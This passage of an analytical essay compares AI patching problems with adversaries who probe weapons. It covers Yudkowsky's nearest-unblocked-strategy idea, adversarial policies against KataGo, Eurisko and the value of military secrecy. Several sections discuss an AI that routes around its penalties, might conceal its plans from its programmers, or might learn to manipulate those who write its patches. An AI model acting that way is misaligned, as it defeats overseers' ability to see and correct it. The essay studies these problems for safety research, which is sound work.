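$$\max_{x}\;\big[\,U(x) - P(x)\,\big] \qquad\qquad \min_{w \,\notin\, A}\; c(w) \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; L(w) \ge \ell$$

On the left, $U$ is the AI's original score and $P$ is the penalty. The right side is the enemy's search for the cheapest attack that does enough harm. The assumption set $A$ corresponds to the penalised options, and patching the weapon makes $A$ larger.

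A correct proof blocks more firmly than a penalty does, because no attack inside $A$ can succeed, however much the enemy spends. With a penalty of 100, a new drug that scored 250 would still be left with 150, and the AI would choose it over jokes.

In both cases the next option tends to be close to the original, but for partly different reasons. Similar plans usually have similar results, so whatever made $X$ score well will probably make $X'$ score well too. An enemy can also keep using his existing missiles, factories and trained crews if the change is small. Lowd and Meek's spammer likewise has a reason to keep changes small, because his message becomes less useful to him the further it departs from his ideal one.

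### The conditions applied to a weapon

An enemy at war is certainly searching for a way to get his missile through, and he doesn't care which, so when one approach fails he will take any other that works. Armies search less thoroughly than an ideal optimiser, and a staff attached to its doctrine can repeat a failing attack for a long time, but Iran changed its timing and targets within days in June 2025.

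How many options the enemy has depends on which part of the attack he varies. No flight path will get a drone past the invented gun if the drone's acceleration stays under the limit of 40 metres per second squared. Here the gun's designers are as well placed as the programmers who forbid the centre square. But the enemy can also vary the temperature he attacks in, the number of drones, the radar noise and the decoys, and nobody can list all the combinations.

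The gun's makers have a complete definition of what they want, because a drone is either destroyed or not. Such a definition spares chess programmers endless patches because they can give it to the program that searches for moves. In the gun's case the enemy does the searching, and the makers cannot give the enemy their goal, so they still need to keep patching. When the searcher is an opponent, a rich space of options is enough to make continual patching necessary.

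An autonomous weapon that picks its own targets can also have Yudkowsky's original problem, because nobody has written a complete definition of a legitimate target. If developers see the software choose an ambulance and add a rule against ambulances, it may next choose an ordinary van carrying wounded people. The software itself moves from $X$ to $X'$, so no enemy needs to be involved.

### What the AI has and the enemy lacks

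The penalty is part of the AI's own goal, and the AI applies it every time it scores a plan, so its programmers can't hide $P$ from it. An enemy, by contrast, has to steal $A$ or fire missiles to find where $A$ ends. Secrecy can therefore help a weapon's owner in a way it can't help the programmers.

An enemy also spends money and time and suffers losses on each new attack, while the AI in Yudkowsky's story loses nothing by comparing plans and will switch for the smallest gain. Suppose that destroying the base is worth $20 million to the enemy. If a patch raises the cost of the cheapest successful attack from $1 million to $30 million, some attacks would still work, but the enemy has no reason to make them. The gun's owner can then stop patching, but the AI's programmers have no similar stopping point unless they make effort count against a plan.

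The programmers are better off in other ways. In the story they can read the AI's plans before it acts and edit its goal, and Yudkowsky grants that an AI that kept allowing this indefinitely might never do the worst thing on its list. But he wouldn't rely on this, since a capable AI might conceal its plans. A weapon's owner usually learns of the enemy's new plan when the attack comes, and he can't edit the enemy's goal. His staff can, however, run whatever trials they like on the weapon, which has no plans to conceal.

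### Firing only inside the envelope

Yudkowsky's remedy is to give the AI a set of approved strategies and forbid everything else by default, instead of listing what it may not do. A weapon designed the same way would fire only at targets inside its verified envelope.

Under this rule, the gun would have let through the drone that swerved at 60 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second, and the interceptor would have ignored the missile that turned 1.95 seconds before impact, even though the weapons had destroyed both targets. The condition $L(w) \ge \ell$ drops out of the enemy's problem, because every attack outside $A$ now succeeds. He can use any missile that the weapon's makers didn't cover, even one the weapon could hit.

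The rule also makes cautious proofs a liability. When a proof understates the conditions in which a weapon works correctly, the weapon has a margin beyond the proved limit that the enemy doesn't know about, but the rule stops it from firing there.

An approved list works well when the danger lies in acting. Holding fire at anything unfamiliar preserves a guarantee that the gun never fires on friendly aircraft. Such a list suits the programmers of the happiness AI, who fear what it will do and lose little if it does nothing. But a base under attack loses a great deal if its gun doesn't fire. Most defensive weapons need to both destroy attackers and spare friends, and a single rule about unfamiliar objects can't serve both purposes.

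### Rule changes and new fleets

Games are useful for studying what happens after a patch because someone usually records each round. In 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, entered the national tournament of a wargame called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron with a fleet designed by his program Eurisko. He had never played the game. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on warships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat wrote in *EURISKO* (1983) that a ship had about 50 parameters with about 10 values each, giving roughly $10^{50}$ possible ships, and that a fleet could contain up to 100 different ones.

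The game's designers had modelled it on a computer and concluded that about 20 huge ships made the best fleet. Most players brought something similar. Eurisko started from such a fleet, varied it, simulated battles between the variants and drew general rules from the winners. Each morning Lenat threw out the rules he thought wrong. Eurisko fought some 10,000 simulated battles, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*. It ended up with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small missile weapons. In a typical tournament battle, Eurisko lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost 5. After four exchanges the enemy had 1 ship left and Eurisko had 46. The fleet also included one tiny ship that no ordinary opponent could hit, which could hold the line indefinitely while the others withdrew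 for repairs.

Eurisko won, and the organisers rewrote the rules to close the loopholes it had found. They banned repairs, for example, which made the unhittable ship nearly worthless. But Lenat noted that the new rules opened different loopholes, and in 1982 Eurisko won again with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships. The organisers planned more changes for 1983, enough to force a complete redesign. According to the discussion forum LessWrong, they also told Lenat that they would cancel the competition if he entered again, and he agreed not to.

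The patches made Eurisko's old designs illegal or useless, but most of the general rules it had learned still held, such as that the best design is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. Those rules gave its second search a head start. An enemy who has beaten one version of an interceptor will likewise know a good deal about the next.

Eurisko's 1982 fleet was nearly the opposite of its 1981 fleet in speed and armour, although both did without the big guns that experienced players thought essential. The example shows that a rich strategy space can hold another winning option after a patch, and it needn't resemble the last one.

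Some of Eurisko's tricks would have no counterpart in a real war. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, and the ship could still fight at full strength. Lenat said that most of the program's findings concerned fine details of the rules and had little bearing on real naval design. He also credited himself with about 60% of the win and Eurisko with 40%, so the search was a joint effort by a person and a program. Lenat is the main source for this account of his own success.

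### Go programs and their patches

The best-documented case comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program could query KataGo's neural network for its move in any position, any number of times, but had no access to the network's internal values.

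The attacker's first successful method exploited a scoring rule. The attacker arranged the board so that KataGo passed too early, then passed as well, ending the game while ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that KataGo may pass only when passing can no longer change the result. The attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games, and KataGo played about as well as before.

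The researchers repeated the training against the patched KataGo and got a different attack. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The ring attack won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

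Training the ring attack took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo, and roughly a hundred times as much as training the passing attack, partly because the researchers also trained it against deeper search. It worked equally well against KataGo without the patch, so the patch hadn't created the weakness. The attacker had first found the way to win that took less compute, as the enemy's minimisation predicts.

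From December 2022, the developer of KataGo started 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions with such rings on the board. By May 2023, KataGo could beat the original attacker without any search, winning 94.1% of 2,000 games according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website with the researchers' game records. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of its games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions.

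Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested KataGo's later versions and two further defences. One was a nine-round arms race in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and then a new attacker trained against KataGo. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of neural network that KataGo used. The table combines both studies.

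| Defence | Old attack's wins afterwards | New attack's wins | Positions searched per move against the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0 of 1,000 | 95.7% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training, to May 2023 | 0 of 50 | 47% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | none | 65% | 4,096 |
| Nine rounds of arms race | a few per cent | 42% | 65,536 |
| Different type of network | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 |

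KataGo searched much less against some of the old attacks than against the new ones. More search makes the program harder to beat, so the table, if anything, understates how far the attackers recovered.

Nearly all the new attacks in the table were rings again, differing in size, position and what lay inside the ring. These differences are subtle to a human player, who can defend against every version about equally well, but each version was largely new to the network. These variants are the closest thing in the evidence to Yudkowsky's $X'$. Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of attack, which makes KataGo needlessly give away two stones. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, and training it took 6% of the computing used to train KataGo. The developer then added examples of both kinds of attack to KataGo's training,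 but a further ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 positions per move. An earlier ring attack had won only 27% against the December version with the same amount of search, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same work, though the two attackers were trained differently.

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. After the arms race, a fresh attacker trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computing won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Stopping any fixed attack also took little computing. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to beat them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully secure and so end the patching, though this had not happened by the ninth round.

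In wartime, an enemy would need a captured copy or a good simulation to test a weapon as freely as these attackers tested KataGo. Once someone has found an attack, though, using it can be easy. One of Wang's colleagues, an expert Go player, learned the ring attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, normally a hopeless handicap.

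A similar result comes from quantum computing, where a program called a decoder uses sensor readings to work out which errors have occurred in the machine. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attacking program that fooled a decoder 91.2% of the time by tampering with its inputs. After the decoder trained on the attacks, the same attacker succeeded 16.2% of the time, and the decoder's ordinary accuracy fell by about 1.5 percentage points. Successful attacks at the sensor that had been the weak point fell by 96%. A retrained attacker then found a weak point at another sensor, which accounted for most of its successes.

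In all these cases, an outsider searched for a way around the patch, and the patched system took no part. The cases are therefore better evidence about weapons than about the AI in Yudkowsky's story, which itself searches for ways around its patches.

### Learning the rule behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, thought that an AI might learn what its patches have in common. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* he imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and they need more patches for blue and red vases. He proposes giving the robot the patches as examples and having it infer that it shouldn't break any vases. More ambitiously, an AI might learn from rules about vases, vacuuming the cat, bleaching paintings and obeying drunk people that it shouldn't imprison small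 children.

Armstrong left open whether any number of examples would be enough, and whether the AI might instead learn to manipulate the people who write the patches. In the comments, one reader argued that neural networks tend to find simple general rules, so a network would learn about vases before white vases. Another replied that this fails when the unwanted rule is the simpler one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" is simpler than any description of what they want. Armstrong later commented that he no longer really agreed with his post.

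KataGo's training came close to testing his idea. Its developer supplied many examples of rings, and the network learned to handle those examples without learning the general rule for defending against them, which a person can explain to a beginner in a few sentences. But KataGo was trained only on Go. An AI with wide knowledge of what people mean might generalise better from the same number of patches, and the Go results don't test that.

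A weapon's makers can use Armstrong's idea without machine learning. If the enemy's missiles have turned late, dived steeply and swerved, the makers can look for what these manoeuvres have in common, perhaps that the path changes when the interceptor has too little time to respond. They can then prove a guarantee against that whole class of manoeuvres. Engineers do the generalising and can check it.

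### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in the comments on Arbital. He agreed that ruling out bad solutions one at a time looks hopeless, and said this is why sensible people won't build an AI that maximises an explicit goal and then try to repair it with penalties. He added that any design with this problem is likely to be unworkable for many other reasons. If nobody can define the goal exactly, he argued, designers should build a system that doesn't maximise an exactly defined goal. He wasn't sure that he and Yudkowsky disagreed.

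Yudkowsky thought the disagreement might be about whether advanced AI systems will end up maximising something whatever their designers intend. Christiano was thinking of systems that choose actions a person would approve of. Yudkowsky expected those to become maximisers too, once somebody worked out the design in detail. They didn't settle the question in that exchange.

Even if Christiano is right, that doesn't help the weapon's owner, because AI designers can choose not to build the optimiser, but the enemy already exists and is looking for a way to defeat the weapon.

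### When patching ends

The cleanest way to end patching is with a single rule that covers every version of an attack. KataGo's rule against early passing banned every pass that could still affect the result, and the later attacks won no games through an early pass. Nobody has written a comparable rule about rings for a Go program to follow.

The invented interceptor shows how a patch can fail to stop similar attacks, and how physical limits can rule those attacks out. Suppose its makers have seen missiles turn 1 second before impact and cut the interceptor's response time from 0.4 to 0.21 seconds, just enough to hit them. The table shows what the enemy can still do with missiles that turn at 50 metres per second squared.

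| Interceptor | Enemy's best turning time | Missile escapes by |
|---|---|---|
| As built | 1.07 s | 10.7 m |
| Response time cut to 0.21 s | 0.56 s | 2.9 m |
| As built, with a warhead that reaches 11 m | none | does not escape |

The faster response stops the attack the makers saw. But the enemy can reset his software to 0.56 seconds and get through again, by a smaller distance. An 11-metre warhead covers the largest possible escape distance, so it stops attacks at every turning time, including those nobody has tried.

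The enemy would next build a stronger missile. If it can turn at 55 metres per second squared, its best turn carries it 14.1 metres clear, beyond the warhead's 11-metre reach. Suppose that no missile of this type can turn at more than 60 metres per second squared without breaking up. Its best turn then gains 19.2 metres, so a warhead that reaches 20 metres stops every steady turn such a missile could make. That warhead would be heavier and make the interceptor slower to turn, so the makers would have to prove the guarantee again.

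This covers every choice of when and how hard to turn. The enemy can still send two missiles close together, turn twice or add decoys, and no law of physics gives the makers a complete list of such tactics. When the list is incomplete, each patch removes one option and may create others, as the new rules did in Traveller. New equipment also gives the enemy more options, as extra computing power did for the happiness AI. Even the limit of 60 may hold only for today's missile materials, and a stronger alloy would make the 20-metre warhead too small.

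## What secrecy buys: a delay, and when the delay is enough

After each patch, the enemy has to look for another way through, and the owner gains if that search takes longer. The usual way to slow the search is to keep the envelope secret. Armed forces that rely on secrecy need it to last only as long as the weapon matters.

### Modes kept back for war

*JP 3-85*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff manual on operations in the electromagnetic spectrum, defines wartime reserve modes as features and procedures of sensors, radios, weapons and countermeasures that help if enemy commanders don't know about them, or misjudge them, until crews first use them. An enemy who learned of such a mode earlier could exploit it or cancel its effect. An example would be a radar frequency on which crews never transmit in peacetime. *JP 3-13.1*, an older Joint Chiefs manual, says forces deliberately hold these modes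 back and rarely use them before a war, so the enemy has little chance to intercept them.

Suppose the invented interceptor's radar has such a mode, a faster setting that cuts its response time from 0.4 to 0.2 seconds. Crews have never used it where anyone could detect it. The enemy has calculated that a missile turning 1 second before impact escapes by 10.6 metres, and has set all its missiles to do that. On the first night of the war, the crews switch to the fast setting. The missiles still move 25 metres, but the interceptor can now cover 25.6, so it hits them.

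After losing a salvo, the enemy has to find out why. Once he does, he can reset his software to turn at 0.53 seconds and escape by 2.7 metres. The mode therefore protects the defender for one night, plus however long the enemy takes to understand it.

### What states reveal and what they hide

In peacetime, a weapon that nobody knows about deters nobody. The political scientists Green and Long (2020) asked in *Conceal or Reveal?* when a state will accept that drawback. They focused on "clandestine capabilities", which need secrecy to work, unlike a new tank, which still works after the enemy has read about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) describes one such capability, American tracking of Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. US leaders kept it secret for fear that the Soviet Union would take countermeasures, such as making its submarines quieter. After a spy ring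 gave the secret away, the Soviet Union did take countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover some of the ability.

Green and Long argue that a state should hide a capability that it cannot replace and that the enemy could easily counter. Their example is CANOPY WING, an American programme to interfere with Soviet military command systems, which is known from East German intelligence sources. The United States seems to have kept silent about it because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily.

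In 1983, by contrast, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet air-defence radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The ability to intercept this traffic was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air-defence forces were slow to change and would have had to spend heavily on new procedures and encryption.

In the 2020 article, the researchers who proposed the theory tested it on the long history of Cold War anti-submarine warfare and found that it held. This is only one case, and states have probably kept other secrets that no historian has found. But the reasoning applies well to a weapon's envelope. It favours hiding the limits, because the interceptor has only one set until its makers change it, and an enemy who learns about the late turn needs only new software to exploit it.

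An enemy can do little, however, with the knowledge that the interceptor works, and it may put him off attacking. James Holmes of the US Naval War College made a similar point in his review of the article (*Article Review 145*, 2020). He suggested disclosing enough about a weapon to convince others of what it can do, such as hit ships at a given distance, while withholding the technical data. He thought the difficulty was judging how much to disclose. A public test of the interceptor against a missile that turns 4 seconds before impact would impress an observer. A test against one that turns at 2 seconds would impress him more, but it would also show him the interceptor working close to its limit.

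An owner can also lie about a weapon. Green and Long describe an alleged American campaign in the 1980s to feed the Soviet Union misleading details about stealth aircraft while letting it see that stealth was real. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth, but this does not prove that the deception was the reason.

The interceptor's owner might plant a test report claiming that the weapon fails against missiles that turn 3 seconds out. In 3 seconds the interceptor can cover 270 metres and the missile moves only 225, so an enemy who trusted the report would lose every missile he sent until he checked his results.

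An enemy who has found a real gap has a clandestine capability too, so Green and Long's reasoning applies to him. If the late turn is his only way through and the owner could close the gap quickly, he should save the turn for an attack that matters. A year without an attack through the gap therefore doesn't prove that the owner's secret is safe.

### Swire's five factors

Computer experts say that there is "no security through obscurity", while the military says that "loose lips sink ships". The law professor Peter Swire compared these two clichés in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), a message announcing his article *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). In the article, he tried to work out when each is right.

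In Swire's model, how much a defender gains by hiding a defensive feature depends on how well the feature stops a first attack, how many attacks there will be, how much an attacker learns from each one, how much attackers tell each other, and how readily the defender can change the feature before the next attack. He ranks each factor as high or low and gives no numbers, which is why a review on Shostack + Friends Blog, *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), called the model "semi-mathematical". The table applies the factors to the interceptor.

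| Factor | Secrecy is worth more when | For the interceptor |
|---|---|---|
| Success against a first attack | it is high | High if the enemy's missiles happen to turn early, zero if they already turn at 1 second |
| Number of attacks | it is low | High in a long war, low if one salvo decides the matter |
| Learning from each attack | it is low | Moderate, since the enemy sees explosions but not always their cause |
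| Sharing among attackers | it is low | High if allies pool their results |
| Defender's speed of change | it is high | High for a radar setting, low for a new motor |

As the first row shows, secrecy helps only against an enemy who would have attacked inside the envelope without knowing its limits. Hiding the limits of Israel's jammers in 1973, for example, would not have stopped the SA-6, which already operated outside them.

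Swire's example of low learning is surveillance, according to Shostack + Friends Blog. People under surveillance learn little from being overheard, so secrecy can help the listener for a long time. A missile crew can learn much more, because they know from an explosion at the target that the missile got through.

The factors also affect each other. An enemy who learns a great deal from each attack gains little if the interceptor he studied last month no longer exists, and a defender who can't change anything can benefit from a secret only once. Ranking the factors as high or low doesn't show which effect is larger, so the owner needs to estimate how long each one takes.

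### Months of protection

Suppose that a war begins with the enemy ignorant of the weapon's limits. He needs $L$ months to learn them (here $L$ is a time, not the loss of the earlier formula) and $F$ months to field a response, such as new missile software. Up to then the weapon is protected. After that he exploits the gap, and the defender needs $R$ months to repair the weapon and re-verify it. The enemy then has to start again. Over a long war,

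$$\text{protected share of time} = \frac{L+F}{L+F+R}$$

With $L=2$, $F=4$ and $R=6$, the weapon is protected for 6 of every 12 months, or 50% of the time. If secrecy doubles the learning time to 4 months, protection rises to 8/14, or 57%. If the makers instead halve the repair time to 3 months, it rises to 6/9, or 67%.

That comparison slightly overstates the advantage of faster repair, because halving $R$ saves three months whereas doubling $L$ adds only two. Cutting two months from the repair time would give 60%. When the protected and exposed periods are equal, as they are here, a month more of secrecy is worth about the same as a month less of repair. Once the protected period is longer, a month less of repair is worth more than a month more of secrecy.

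The length of the war matters at least as much. A war shorter than six months ends before the enemy exploits anything, so secrecy protects the weapon throughout. The table gives the protected share of longer wars, counted in months from the start.

| | 8 months | 12 months | 24 months | Very long war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Learning takes 4 months | 100% | 67% | 67% | 57% |
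| Repair takes 3 months | 75% | 75% | 75% | 67% |
| No repair | 75% | 50% | 25% | towards 0% |
| No repair, learning takes 4 months | 100% | 67% | 33% | towards 0% |

In an eight-month war, keeping the secret longer helps more than repairing the weapon faster, because the longer secret lasts the whole war and the faster repair would come too late. By the twelfth month, faster repair helps more. If nobody repairs the weapon, secrecy adds the same two months whether the war lasts one year or ten.

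The benefit of the extra months also depends on $F$. If the enemy's response is a software change that takes 1 month, doubling the learning time from 2 to 4 months raises the share from 33% to 45%. If he has to build a new airframe, which takes 24 months, the same doubling raises it only from 81% to 82%. Secrecy therefore matters most for behavioural rules, such as the interceptor's assumption about when missiles turn, and least for physical bounds.

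All these figures assume that the makers start work on a repair only when the enemy attacks through the gap. If they instead begin the next version as soon as they deliver the last one, they finish it in month six, just as the enemy is ready, and the weapon is never exposed. If learning takes him only 1 month instead of 2, he can exploit the gap for one month in every six, so the protected share is 83%. With this plan, secrecy gives the makers enough time when $L+F$ is at least as long as $R$. But they have to change the weapon in a way that makes what the enemy has learned useless, without knowing what he has learned. Changing a radar's behaviour might do that, but making the same weapon a little faster might not.

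### What the model leaves out

The most dangerous simplification is assuming that the enemy starts learning when the war starts, since he may have started years earlier. If he got the test report from a spy like Tolkachev and fielded his response in peacetime, he can exploit the gap from the first day. The defender's repair then arrives as the war ends, so a six-month war that looked completely safe is exposed throughout.

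An owner who thinks there is a one in four chance that this has happened can expect his weapon to be protected for 75% of a six-month war on average, but it will actually be protected either for the whole war or for none of it.

The model also uses the same values for every cycle, but the enemy may learn the second version faster than the first, given the sort of head start Eurisko had in its second tournament. If $L$ falls from 2 months to 1 after the first repair, later cycles give 45% instead of 50%.

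Repair may take longer than the engineering does, because the defender first has to notice that the enemy has found a gap, and the first few misses look like bad luck. If an interceptor normally misses 10% of missiles, two misses in ten are weak evidence of a gap. The time the defender spends deciding whether something is wrong counts towards $R$, and an enemy can lengthen it by using the gap sparingly.

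Protection also matters more in some months than in others. The enemy can save his discovery for the week of an offensive, so a weapon that was protected 90% of the time may fail in the 10% that decides the war. An exposed weapon still has some value, though, because it stops missiles that don't exploit the gap and forces the enemy to keep using special missiles or tactics to get through.

### Window

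In the Second World War, both sides kept secret that bombers could fill enemy radar screens with false echoes by dropping strips of aluminium foil. The British code-named the strips Window, and Americans called them chaff. One packet could return an echo as large as a B-17 bomber's, according to Smithsonian Magazine (2023). German radar operators assumed that an echo of a certain kind came from an aircraft, and the foil made that assumption false very cheaply.

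The British did not use Window at first because they feared that the Luftwaffe would copy it and blind British radar in its own raids. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* records that the Germans had considered the idea and dropped it for the same reason. *Düppel considerations*, an article on the history of German radar, reports that the Germans had tested it since 1941 under the name Düppel and strictly limited any mention of it. Wikipedia's *Chaff (countermeasure)* notes that for over a year each side knew how to jam the other's radar with foil but did not do so.

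Window is weak evidence that secrecy protects, because each side could discover the weakness by testing its own radar, without stealing anything. In the model, $L$ was already zero, and $F$ was short, since foil is easy to make. Yet the protection lasted because each side feared what would follow if it struck first, and that fear rested partly on ignorance. If the British had known that the Germans already had Düppel, they would not have worried about teaching them the trick, although they could still have worried about provoking them to use it.

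Green and Long's two considerations are whether a state can replace its capability and whether the enemy can counter it, so they don't include that fear of copying. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), a published exchange about Green and Long's article, is closer to that subject.

The balance changed when the Allies gained the upper hand in the air and had less to fear from German bombers. The War Cabinet approved Window on 15 July 1943, and the RAF used it ten days later on the way to Hamburg, according to the History Learning Site. A German radar station on Heligoland reported what looked like 11,000 bombers. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, puts the real number at 746, which dropped 92 million strips weighing about 40 tons in total. A newspaper article reprinted in *Heinl radio business letter* (1945) described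 the RAF's losses as the lowest for any heavy attack on Germany.

The Germans had known about this gap in their envelope for two years but had not repaired it. Their scientists knew exactly what the strips were, but the operators on duty that night were still helpless.

German night defence had relied on Himmelbett, a system in which ground controllers used radar to guide fighters. According to Weapons and Warfare, Window put an end to it. The Luftwaffe had a partial substitute available. Another article on the same blog reports that on 27 June, four weeks before Hamburg, Major Hajo Herrmann had proposed sending single-engined fighters against the bombers without radar guidance. The pilots would find their targets by the light of searchlights, flares and burning cities.

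So part of the German answer to Window existed before Window did, and the speed of their recovery is little evidence of how long a repair takes from scratch. British crews evidently didn't expect the advantage to last, and many flew all the missions they could before the Germans found a countermeasure.

### The threat that nuclear plants must meet

US nuclear power plants have for decades based their security on an adversary model whose details are secret. The model, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls the design basis threat, describes the attackers that a plant's guards must be ready to defeat (GAO, *Nuclear Power Plants*, 2006).

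The commission does publish an outline of the attack that guards must be able to stop, but the outline omits the number of attackers. Congressional Research Service (2006) summarised changes that the commission had proposed, under which attackers may come in several teams from several directions, be willing to die, know which parts of the plant to hit, arrive by boat, and combine a vehicle bomb with another assault.

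On Swire's factors, this is one of the best places for secrecy. Attacks are rare, and a terrorist group probably gets only one attempt, so it can't find the guards' limit by trial and error. An attacker who wants to bring one more man than the guards train for has to learn the number from a person or a document. But many people know it. Wells (2006) told Congress in *Nuclear Power* that the United States had 103 reactors at 65 sites, and the people who run the guard force at each site need to know what they are guarding against.

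It is impossible to tell from the record whether the secrecy has worked. No terrorist group has mounted an assault of this kind on an American plant, but the reason may be the hidden number, the visible guards and fences, or a lack of interest. The commission takes years to change its adversary model, so the model relies heavily on its limits staying hidden. The commission revised the model in April 2003, 19 months after the attacks of September 2001, whose planners had at one stage considered nuclear plants as targets. Its final rules, which a 2005 law required, were due in May 2007.

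Official criticism focused on where those limits came from. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) objected that the staff who assessed the threat also collected the views of the nuclear industry, which pays for the guards. It recommended separating the two jobs and giving the commissioners explicit criteria for deciding what to include. According to GAO, the commission responded by giving other branches the job of collecting the industry's comments, which would begin only after the threat staff had finished an initial assessment. Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight, a campaign group, went further, telling a House subcommittee of the industry's "inappropriate influence".

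If she was right, the secret number partly reflected what the industry was willing to pay for. Secrecy can't correct that kind of error. It stops an attacker from planning an assault just over the limit, but it doesn't stop one who brings a bigger team because he thinks the job needs it.

Part of the limit is legal. An older rule, prompted by fear that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida, excuses plant owners from defending against enemy states. Congressional Research Service (2008) reports that the nature of the design basis threat remained a fundamental concern for critics. It also reports that Congress had required the commission to consider 12 factors when revising the threat, including large explosives, modern weapons and attackers with sophisticated knowledge of a plant. The list pushed the commission to start from what attackers might do, as an adversary model should.

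### How long software flaws stay secret

Measurements of how long a secret lasts are rare, because the people who hold secrets don't share them. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) reports a study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research organisation, who got access to a collection of more than 200 zero-day flaws from 2002 to 2016. A zero-day flaw is one that the software's maker doesn't know about and so can't patch. About 40% of the flaws in the collection were still unknown to the public.

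The flaws stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after they were privately discovered. About a quarter lasted a decade or longer, while another quarter lasted less than 18 months before somebody patched them or a software upgrade made them useless, according to The Intercept (2017). Severe flaws did not come to light faster than minor ones, nor did flaws in widely available programs. Outsiders found only about 5.7% of a given stockpile within a year. The Federal Times reported that building a working attack from a flaw took a median of 22 days, so $F$ in software can be less than a month.

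These numbers can support opposite conclusions about a weapon, depending on who finds the gap. If the interceptor's own engineers find it and keep quiet while they repair it, a 5.7% yearly chance that somebody else finds it is reassuring, because they would probably finish the repair first. If the enemy finds it, the owner might remain unaware for 6.9 years while the enemy could use it. With that period (83 months) as the repair time in the model and the original six months of protection, the protected share is about 7%.

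Both readings overstate the similarity between software flaws and gaps in a weapon. Hackers spread their attention over a vast amount of software, so nobody may be looking at the faulty line. An enemy at war has a strong reason to study the weapon that keeps destroying his missiles, so he should find a gap in it much faster than 5.7% a year suggests. The owner should also notice an attack sooner, because a missile that gets through leaves a crater, whereas a hacker can copy files for years without leaving any obvious sign.

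Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND's collection of flaws was small and possibly unusual, as Ablon and Bogart acknowledged. The RAND figures also measure when a flaw becomes public, while a government worries that a rival will find it and tell nobody. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, a representative of Exodus, a company that had supplied such a flaw to a law enforcement customer, put the average life closer to one year, with a range of one month to three years. He based this on his own firm's experience, and he thought patching and disclosure had become much more common over the previous five years.

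The two estimates come from the same year, but an average of 1 year and an average of 6.9 years lead to very different policies. Both describe flaws found before 2017. Software tools for finding flaws have improved a great deal since then, so a secret flaw today may well have a shorter life than either average.

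## What secrecy costs, and the case for disclosure

Cryptographers design systems to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key, a short string of characters that sets up the system for particular messages and that users can change whenever they like. In an 1883 article on military ciphers in a French journal, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the same assumption in 1949, that "the enemy knows the system being used". He defended it as pessimistic and therefore safe, and as realistic in the long run because the enemy will eventually find out how the system works.

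### Why a weapon's limits are not like a key

A cipher can obey Kerckhoffs's rule because its key is very hard to guess and easy to replace. A key of 128 bits has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values. An enemy who owns the machine and tries a trillion keys a second would need about $10^{19}$ years to try them all, and he couldn't tell from a wrong guess whether he was close. If the key leaks, its users pick another.

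Unlike a cryptographic key, the interceptor's limits are easy to find by trial and hard to change if they leak. Each clean firing ruled out half of the remaining range, so four were enough to find the edge of its envelope. If the 0.4-second lag leaks, the makers need new hardware to change it. Any other string would work as well as a given key, so nothing in the machine's behaviour has to reveal the key, whereas the lag shows every time an interceptor chases a missile that its enemy can track.

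Some parts of a weapon resemble keys. Crews can change a radar's frequencies or friendly aircraft's identification codes, and a reserve mode is like a key that lasts for one battle. For the rest of the weapon, Kerckhoffs's rule is still useful as advice to plan for an enemy who knows the assumption set. But even an interceptor's owner who follows that advice loses protection against late turns when the design leaks, whereas a cipher stays secure.

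### Anderson's tie

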